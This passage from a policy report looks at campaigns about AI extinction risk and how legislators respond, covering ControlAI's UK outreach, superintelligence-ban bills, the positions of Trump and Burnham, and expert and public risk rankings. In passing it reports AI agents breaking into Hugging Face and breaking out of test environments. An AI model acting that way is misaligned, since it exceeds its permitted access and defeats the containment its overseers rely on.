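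In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour make a moral case against hiding one's beliefs about AI. They had heard many people in AI safety reason that stopping the race to build artificial general intelligence would be best but isn't feasible, so it is better to ask for something that is. According to this reasoning, anyone who admits to extreme beliefs will get less of a hearing on the feasible proposals, so it makes sense to be tactical while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief is itself lying if it predictably leaves people believing something false.

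Suppose an adviser thinks only a halt would be safe but tells a minister that a licensing scheme is needed. The adviser may sincerely want licensing, and everything they say may be true. But if the minister leaves thinking the adviser considers licensing sufficient, the adviser has misled them about what they most needed to know.

Some readers objected that a lie of omission is not a lie. According to the follow-up *On Lies and Liars*, one of them pointed out that witnesses in court swear separately to tell "the whole truth", which would be unnecessary if leaving things out counted as lying. But courts demand the whole truth because a witness can deceive a jury without saying anything false. Campaigners can't fully meet that standard, though, since they may have only thirty seconds of someone's attention and no leaflet can contain everything its author believes.

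Others objected more to the accusation than to the principle. One commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* called the post misleading and needlessly adversarial. Another described a policy of answering questions honestly and often pointing out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, while adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. A participant in the discussion *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* also thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and after moving to Washington had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government. But the participant agreed that when some people hide their full beliefs, it becomes harder for everyone else to be honest.

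Events in September 2026 seem to support this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called them a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a belief to themselves discover that others share it and start to say so. In *AI #185*, Mowshowitz wrote that the cascade had already begun when Coxon resigned, and that the resignation turned it into an avalanche. If so, years of tactful silence had made the fear look rarer than it was, and each person's silence gave others a reason to keep quiet too.

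None of this makes it deceitful to start with jobs. Listeners know that campaigners choose what to say first, and a doctor who starts with the symptom the patient came in about isn't hiding the diagnosis. An opening is deceitful when it leaves people with a false belief about something that would change their decision. By that standard, campaigners may lead with jobs if they believe what they say about jobs, ask for measures that would help workers, and admit to fearing extinction when anyone asks. But it is deceitful to tell a town that its wells will run dry while privately thinking that data centres use a trivial amount of water, or to collect signatures for retraining schemes and present them to Congress as support for a ban on superintelligence.

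The harder cases involve people who never think to ask. Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use present harms to win rules against catastrophic ones, so no journalist or legislator could accuse them of hiding it. But a father who signs a petition about chatbots will not have read it. One sentence on the petition page would tell him that the organisers also want to prevent AI from escaping human control. Some people would then decide not to sign, but they would otherwise have had reason to feel cheated later. Sanders avoided the problem at the Pro-Human Assembly by raising both concerns.

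## What moves policymakers

Campaigners try to win over the public largely because they expect politicians to follow public opinion. But politicians also listen to lobbyists, officials, party leaders and each other, so a message that persuades voters may have little effect in a legislature. Researchers know something about what gets lawmakers' attention, but much less about what makes them pass a law.

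### Emails to 7,300 offices

The strongest causal evidence comes from a field experiment on American state legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each email also framed AI as either an ethical matter or a matter of economic and technological competition. One story was about the race between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

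Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar about AI, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

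Both increases are relative to the control group's rate. If 5 percent of the control offices engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7 percent, or 17 more offices in every thousand. The control group's actual rate may well have been low. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that a follow-up survey emailed to 7,355 legislators that December drew only 129 responses, about 2 percent, though answering a survey takes longer than clicking.

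The experiment suggests that campaigners against biased software can get legislators' attention without presenting their cause as a contest with China. It did not test messages about extinction, and it took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI engaged more than others, so the subject may have appealed to them partly because it was new. Clicking a link also carries none of the political risk of a vote, which can lose a legislator donations or a seat.

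### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied whether members of Congress take up AI as a topic after the public does. Schiff used 4.9 million tweets about AI by the public and 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and counted how many used each of three frames.

| Frame | Main subjects | Share of public tweets | Share of Congress's tweets |
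|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Economic growth, productivity, new industries | 19% | 28% |
| Ethics | Bias, inequality, rights, safety | 5% | 28% |
| Competition | The race with China, national security | 4% | 13% |

Schiff then tested whether public tweets helped to predict Congress's later tweets. In simplified form, the model is:

attention in Congress now = *a* × earlier attention in Congress + *b* × earlier public attention + chance

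If *b* is reliably above zero, the public leads Congress. *b* was reliably above zero for AI in general and for the innovation frame, but not for ethics. Members of Congress tweeted about ethics as often as about innovation, so they apparently took their lead on it from somebody other than the public.

The innovation frame was mostly about growth and industry, so the result doesn't show that Congress would respond to warnings about layoffs. Schiff cautions that the method gives only limited evidence of cause. A product launch could prompt both the public and members of Congress to tweet, with the public reacting faster. In an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, so AI may have been an exception even then.

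State legislators may be more responsive. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes the centre's study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. State lawmakers followed the concerns of politically engaged partisans in their own state and of members of Congress. Local media had a moderate influence, while presidents and national outlets such as CNN had no substantial effect. If this still holds, Coxon's television interviews will have reached state legislators mainly through constituents who took up the subject afterwards.

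### Incidents that open a chance for a law

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the agenda of the public and policymakers. In John Kingdon's account, a law becomes possible when politicians recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. An incident supplies the problem and may improve the mood, but it rarely supplies the solution, so campaigners benefit from having a draft bill ready.

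The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 worked somewhat like a focusing event, although it was a product launch, not a disaster. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Members of Congress also proposed more bills on AI, with 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, but only 14 became law.

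Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences on the officials. The pause letter appeared shortly before the second survey, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement while that survey was under way. These warnings could have caused some of the increase, though officials who had just tried ChatGPT could already see for themselves that AI had changed.

A British case shows how an incident can give ministers a reason to hurry a bill they already have. In late November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for energy, water, health services and data centres. Within days it promised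 to pass the bill and to add a review of whether the rules should also cover government services (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI won most of its support in Britain before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so its campaign is a useful test of whether catastrophe framing can persuade politicians without a dramatic incident beforehand. About three staff members emailed politicians they had never met, offered a briefing on extinction risk, and asked each one to sign a public statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that they had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, and that 48.5 percent of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterward.

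These figures come from ControlAI and people who work with it, but outsiders have partly confirmed them. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the campaign, including a former defence secretary. The start date is less certain. ControlAI's collaborators give December 2024, ControlAI gives November on its website, and one of its staff gives September in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*.

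Counting from the earlier date makes the campaign look slower, but it was still fast. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament and the rest in the devolved legislatures. From September 2024, ControlAI gained about 56 Westminster supporters a year. Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year on an issue politicians already knew well.

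Politicians did sign a statement about extinction, although some MPs and aides had told ControlAI that nobody would. The wording, however, made signing easier. The opening sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have stated that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A politician can endorse that sentence without believing in the risk. The signatories then say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

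The campaign shows that politicians will sign a warning about extinction. It doesn't show whether the warning attracted more of them than another subject would have, because nobody made the same approach to a similar group with a message about jobs or children. Politicians who think the idea is absurd also probably declined to meet ControlAI, which would raise the share who signed after a meeting.

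Some signatories went further. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In one, on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead what Davies (2026) called the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

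The most ambitious step was a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. It defines the banned systems as those able to damage "the security of the United Kingdom" by displacing or subverting human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel's speech to the Commons, in which he described such an AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged MPs to "take back control". Sobel was still warning of a catastrophe, the permanent loss of control, but he presented it as a matter of national sovereignty, which is more familiar to MPs than the end of humanity.

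Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group was smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, as one would expect when campaigners ask for more. The government refused, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

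ControlAI had mostly reached politicians who don't control the parliamentary timetable. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign, which helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, took three and a half years. The organization had well over 100 staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. If that campaign is a fair guide, signatures are an early stage, and ControlAI will need a much larger public campaign or a sympathetic minister.

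### Burnham and human control

Burnham's statement of 30 November came closer to what ControlAI wanted. The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI and offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

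None of this is law. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts the timetable will hold, given how Burnham's first four months in office have gone.

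Campaigners can claim some credit, but several other causes fit at least as well. The table lists them in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September onwards | Coxon and other insiders warn of extinction | Burnham's interest in an agreement |
| 11 September | MPs and peers ask Burnham to use the G20 presidency | The choice of the G20 |
| Late November | Cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions | The urgency of the November statement |
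| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The focus on AI that improves itself |
| 29 November | The AI Security Institute writes to Burnham | The focus on human control |

Burnham had already announced the G20 plan by 22 September (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), so the cyberattack cannot have inspired it. The letter from MPs and peers, sent less than two weeks before the plan, may have influenced it, but a prime minister about to chair the G20 needs a theme, and AI was an obvious one that month. The institute probably had more to do with what Burnham said in November, since a government will trust its own experts more readily than a campaign group. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according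 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham also used both framings. The statement warned of losing control of AI and of an attack on the computers that pay people's benefits. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also built its case on recent incidents, such as AI agents that broke out of test environments. The committee wanted stronger safeguards partly because people won't adopt AI that they don't trust. It proposed compulsory incident reports, controls on AI that companies use internally, and a power to stop dangerous systems. A minister could support all of these for the sake of economic growth without mentioning extinction.

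### The Sanders and Casar bill

No bill has responded more literally to the extinction warnings than the one Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI and send violators to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

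The September warnings probably helped the bill get noticed, but they did not create it. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Pinsent Masons already cited a report that Sanders was about to introduce it. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) connects the bill with incidents involving AI agents. The midterm elections were also six weeks away, and Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates had "got to start talking about it now".

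Congress has not passed the bill, which had little chance in 2026 with a Republican majority and a president in favour of rapid AI development. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the proposals they are preparing for January would require independent tests of advanced AI, protect consumers and make companies liable for harm (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)). Casar now says that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress (Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026)). The original bill was extreme, so it may have helped these milder proposals by making them look reasonable, but Democrats had their own reasons to propose tests and liability.

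Milder bills about catastrophe also existed before September. In June, a House Democrat and a House Republican released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A legislator can take catastrophe seriously and still propose something the industry likes. By late November, Congress had passed none of its many proposals. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames a fight between committees over who would be in charge, which no choice of framing will resolve.

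### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In a post that month, quoted by ABC News, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

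The tone has changed more than the policy. Trump has created a task force and accepted guardrails in principle, but has not backed a law that would require them. The US government's body for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The extinction warnings may have contributed to the change of tone, especially because Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But an election was also approaching, and large majorities of voters wanted rules for AI. The Hugging Face incident had given security officials a reason to worry that was unrelated to campaigners, and a president who wants to beat China also has reason to fear AI systems that attack American companies. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each of these mattered.

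### How an issue becomes partisan

Trump's opinion affects more than his own decisions, because many voters and legislators take their position on an unfamiliar issue from their party's leaders. Jacobson and colleagues examined why this did not happen with AI for a while. They combined their survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with four case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. In those years, neither party owned the issue and few politicians had fixed views on it. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide the parties.

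| Trigger | How it divides the parties | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | It connects AI with an existing quarrel | Facial recognition becomes part of the argument about race and policing |
| Remedy | It raises the question of how big government should be | A new federal department, or a universal basic income |
| Advocates | One party distrusts them | Civil rights groups or technology executives lead the campaign |
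| Policy area | The parties already have opposing positions there | Data centres become a matter of environmental regulation |

Successful sponsors avoided these triggers. They relied on academics whom both parties respected, proposed flexible rules, and placed issues in whichever policy area had the most favourable politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator worried about biased algorithms could start with insurance prices instead of policing. ControlAI similarly wrote a bill about extinction in the language of national security.

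This became harder after 2022, as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from setting up study groups to proposing binding rules. There may also have been less early agreement than it appears, because Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, which leaves out any bills that died in partisan fights.

On this account, the parties can disagree about the remedy even when they agree about the danger. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, but that the Democrats were more supportive of regulation. The September polls showed a similar pattern.

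A message about jobs can therefore be safe or risky depending on the policy it proposes. Among the local officials, 76 percent supported retraining, while 58 percent opposed a universal basic income. A campaign against a data centre can appeal to both parties if it focuses on household bills and local control, but it will probably lose Republicans if it focuses on carbon emissions. Campaigning against biased policing software is riskier, because the parties were arguing about police and race long before AI.

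Extinction has no such history, and no party gains from it. In Britain, ControlAI's supporters came from across the political spectrum, and its staff member found that a politician's background mattered more in a briefing than their party did. In the United States, however, the best-known proposal to prevent extinction now sets off two of the four triggers, because it comes from a left-wing senator and includes a new federal department. Bannon's support for a halt shows that the right has not rejected the cause. But if Republicans come to associate the cause with Sanders's bill, many may reject it before they consider the danger.

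That would matter a great deal in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress but Trump can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so any AI law that Trump opposes will need many Republican votes.

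## How attention-led campaigns can distort priorities

Republican legislators already vote for some kinds of AI law. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted eight states under full Republican control that had passed rules in 2026 on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. None had passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Campaigners who fear catastrophe can see the chatbot laws as a first step towards stricter ones, or as a sign that legislators deal with whatever the public has heard most about. If the second interpretation is right, a campaign that follows public attention will reinforce that tendency.

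### How one case becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses the availability heuristic to explain how alarm about a risk can feed on itself. An availability cascade begins when a striking event gives people an easily remembered example and they start reacting to each other's reactions.

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Reporters cover the death, and people then have a case in mind when they wonder how dangerous chatbots are. Some parents who know little about the subject conclude from their neighbours' alarm that the danger must be serious, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Other parents have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to a child's death, which is a reputational cascade. Reporters then look for similar deaths, campaigners organise around them, and each story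 makes the next seem more typical. Eventually legislators pass a law about teenagers and chatbots.

Alarm can spread on little evidence without anyone being irrational. A busy parent does learn something from other people's alarm. But if each person became worried because the previous one was, ten worried people may have only one person's evidence among them.

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Kuran and Sunstein cite, helps explain why the attention a risk receives can have so little to do with its size. In a group of ten legislators, for example, one might sponsor a bill on any AI harm, another would join if one colleague had already signed, another if two had, and so on up to nine. All ten would end up as sponsors. But if the legislator who needed one colleague needed two for an equally serious harm, nobody would follow the first legislator, and that bill would have only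 one sponsor.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and they find them in companies and governments as well as in campaign groups. They think a cascade can do good by making a society face a problem it has long ignored, and one of their examples is the struggle for black civil rights. But they worry about cascades that exaggerate minor risks and produce wasteful laws. To prevent these, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and setting up a public database of scientific information about risks.

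The warnings of September 2026 also spread like a cascade. Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade", in which people began to say what they already believed, whereas people in a reputational cascade say what they think others want to hear. But a listener can't easily tell the two apart, and many who became worried that month were relying on what others seemed to believe. Attention to extinction, like attention to chatbots, can grow faster than the evidence.

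### Hazardous waste, radon and disease

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers built around a chemical dump. Public alarm about it in 1978 helped persuade Congress to create Superfund, a programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Within a decade, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had evidence that such sites were not among the country's worst environmental risks.

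For the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and damage to things such as buildings and views. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), by the head of the agency's policy office, compares the results with national polls and the agency's own efforts. The table shows four of the clearest mismatches.

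| Problem | Experts' estimate of the risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and property, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. The agency spent several billion dollars a year on cleaning up waste but only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. In polls from the time, 76 percent of Americans called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought any waste was close enough to threaten their own health.

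The mismatch doesn't prove that the agency was wasting money. A risk may look small because a government has spent heavily on controlling it, as with water pollution from factories. Morgenstern thought this explanation failed for hazardous waste, where the risks looked low even without a long history of spending. But the experts had not considered how much it would cost to reduce each risk, and a million dollars may save more lives if spent on a moderate risk than on a large one that nobody knows how to control. They also lacked good data on most of the problems, so they relied largely on judgement.

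EPA's outside scientific advisers returned to the subject in *Reducing Risk* (1990). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the advisers also found that funding was closer to public opinion than to scientific assessments. They were reviewing the 1987 results, so their finding was not fully independent confirmation.

Global warming resembles an AI catastrophe more than the other problems do. In 1987 its worst effects were far off, most people had experienced nothing like it, and no one was obviously to blame. Experts ranked it high because those effects could be enormous. A campaigner who chose environmental causes by their popularity that year would not have chosen global warming.

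The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best measured campaigners' influence more directly in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), using data on 53 diseases over 19 years. Advocacy groups won more federal research money for their own diseases and also changed how politicians thought about the whole budget. Politicians came to see patients, not scientists, as the people who benefited from research money, so how deserving the patients seemed began to matter, which put diseases that people blame on the sufferer at a disadvantage. But advocacy also encouraged comparisons of how much the government spent on each disease per death, which helped expose neglect.

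AI campaigns could favour sympathetic victims in the same way. Almost everyone feels for a child harmed by a chatbot. Someone whose job application was rejected by biased software may never find out why, let alone campaign about it, and extinction has no victims yet. No one has a figure like spending per death that would allow a fair comparison of the three.

### What estimates of risk leave out

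A gap between public and expert views of a risk is a distortion only if the experts are measuring the right thing. The psychologist Paul Slovic questioned whether they are in "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in *Science*. He found that experts' ratings of a danger closely followed the number of deaths it caused, while the public also considered other qualities. People worried more about dangers they dreaded, could not control or had not agreed to, and about dangers that fell on people who gained little in return.

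Slovic considered these reasonable concerns. A skier who accepts the risk of a broken neck can object to a much smaller risk from a factory next door without being inconsistent. Morgenstern acknowledged that the EPA's experts had deliberately left out whether each risk was voluntary or fair. A town that wanted its waste dump cleaned up before anyone tested its basements for radon, a natural radioactive gas, may have understood the numbers and thought that the company responsible for the dump owed it something.

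The same reasoning supports several campaigns about present harms from AI. People who live beside a data centre put up with the noise and perhaps higher bills while most of the profit goes elsewhere, and a lonely 13-year-old can't meaningfully consent to the risks of a companion chatbot. But it supports the campaign about extinction risk at least as strongly. Most people never agreed to that risk and none could escape it. Catastrophic potential is also one of the qualities Slovic connected with dread. For much the same reasons, nuclear power frightened people far more than its death toll could explain.

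By Slovic's account, an AI catastrophe should frighten people a great deal, but extinction came last in the American and British message tests. Perhaps most participants had never seriously imagined extinction, whereas everyone had some picture of a nuclear accident. If so, the low ranking reflects unfamiliarity more than considered values and could change quickly after an event like the attack on Hugging Face.

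### How experts and the public rank AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. Of 24 risks, the specialists rated only those they knew about professionally, estimating how severe the harm would be over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). All of them could also choose, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most.

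At about the same time, in November and December, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans which of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. Anthropic (2026), which has a stake in the subject, ran the survey and published the results. The table gives the top five answers to each question.

| Rank | Experts: severity, out of 5 | Experts: share naming it a top concern | Americans: share who worry about it |
|---|---|---|---|
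| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | Job loss (64%) |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states (3.49) | Centralisation of power (23.5%) | Dependence on AI for thinking (56%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) | Misinformation (52%) |
| 4 | Centralisation of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) | Criminal use (under 50%) |
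| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) | Surveillance (under 50%) |

The experts gave their highest severity estimates to weapons, a reckless race to build AI, and "dangerous capabilities". Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse or because the AI itself goes wrong. The public's top fear was about work, and the closest match to its second fear, overreliance on AI, ranked only 20th in the experts' severity estimates. Americans were less likely to worry about AI "going rogue" than about people misusing it for crime, surveillance or terrorism.

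The two groups differ less than they first appear to. Misinformation is on both lists, and the experts took job loss seriously even though it isn't in their top five. They gave "inequality and unemployment" an 11 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years even if governments and companies took practical precautions, compared with 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12 percent for environmental harm.

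Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these percentages are not estimates of extinction. A wave of layoffs could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. A campaigner therefore can't use the study to show that experts would put extinction ahead of jobs.

Experts also disagree among themselves. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks on the five-point scale. Each expert could choose three of 24 risks as top concerns, so if they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by at most 12.5 percent of them. The most popular choice received about twice that, so nearly three quarters of the experts left it out. They differed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Overreliance ranked low for severity but eighth among their top concerns.

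People who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than most of their colleagues, and those who study a particular risk may take it especially seriously. Only 34 of the 272 participants rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study's ranking is a useful check on public opinion, but a legislator who followed it exactly would be relying on very small differences between uncertain guesses.

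The public's ranking of AI risks depends on the poll. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) puts misinformation first, with 86 percent at least somewhat concerned, ahead of job loss at 82 percent and bias at 81 percent. GZERO Media (2026) described an international poll in which the most common fears included loss of human control over advanced AI, job losses and misuse. A politician who wants to follow public opinion could therefore justify several lists of priorities.

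### What American states have enacted

The effects of attention are clearer in laws than in polls. The table uses Brennen's counts, with data-centre laws counted separately from AI laws. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose systems.

| Subject | Laws in 2025 | Laws in 2026, to 1 July | What the laws mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 | 109 | Many different things |
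| Data centres | 37 | 28 | Protect other electricity customers, add oversight, end tax breaks |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 | Require warnings and steps to prevent self-harm and sexual content for minors |
| Frontier models | 2 | 0 | Require safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports |

Illinois legislators had passed a frontier AI bill by July that would add yearly outside audits, but it was not yet law. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the frontier AI laws.

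Brennen gives no total for deepfakes. Nearly every state has passed some law against them since 2019, mainly to stop fake sexual images and deceptive election material. Both parties are now active on fake sexual images, among other subjects.

The rise from two chatbot laws to 14 is consistent with a cascade, since it followed the publicity in August 2025 about the death of Adam Raine and similar cases. But legislators also had a legal reason to choose this subject. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome and to leave some areas alone, including child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted plenty of attention anyway, but some of the shift towards them probably reflects the order rather than public alarm.

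The number of laws is also a poor measure of their reach. California and New York passed the two frontier laws in 2025. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, one law there can affect the most powerful models more than a dozen laws elsewhere can. In both states, concern about children did not prevent a law about severe risks. California's governor signed the frontier law two weeks before signing the state's law on companion chatbots, and New York also acted on both subjects that year.

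Efforts to regulate some present harms have also done badly. Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado passed the best-known law of this kind in 2024, but its legislators have since narrowed it considerably. Critics of extinction warnings often cite biased software as the harm that those warnings distract from. Legislators in American states have given it less attention and chatbots and data centres more, which suggests that it can be hard to draw attention to an invisible harm, whether present or future. Companies and the federal government also opposed such laws, so lack of attention is not the whole explanation.

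Most state AI laws place no duties on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, or 12 percent, contained rules specifically for those who develop or deploy AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that legislators had moved away from sweeping frameworks towards narrower laws that often rely on transparency. One would expect this pattern if legislators wrote each law in response to one vivid complaint, but also if the industry lobbied hard against broad laws.

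### The complaint about Bletchley

Some critics think the British government paid too much attention to human extinction. Just before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. They complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and concentrated on remote risks from the most advanced systems. They wanted it to consider people who had been fired or unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm.

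Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar point in London during the summit. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". This is a good argument for helping the man, but it changes the meaning of "existential", because his loss, though terrible, leaves other people alive to put it right.

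The criticism of the agenda was fair, since most of the sessions on risk were related to catastrophe. The summit also launched Britain's AI Safety Institute, and when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they left bias out of its work. But they also wanted the institute to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, so fear of extinction was not the only reason for leaving bias out.

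Britain had already acted on some present harms from digital technology. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit opened. It is now the best example for campaigners who hope public anger about a present harm can lead to much broader rules.

### The Online Safety Act

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father began campaigning publicly in 2019. In 2022, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. News coverage focused at first on harmful posts, then increasingly on how companies design their platforms and recommend material to children.

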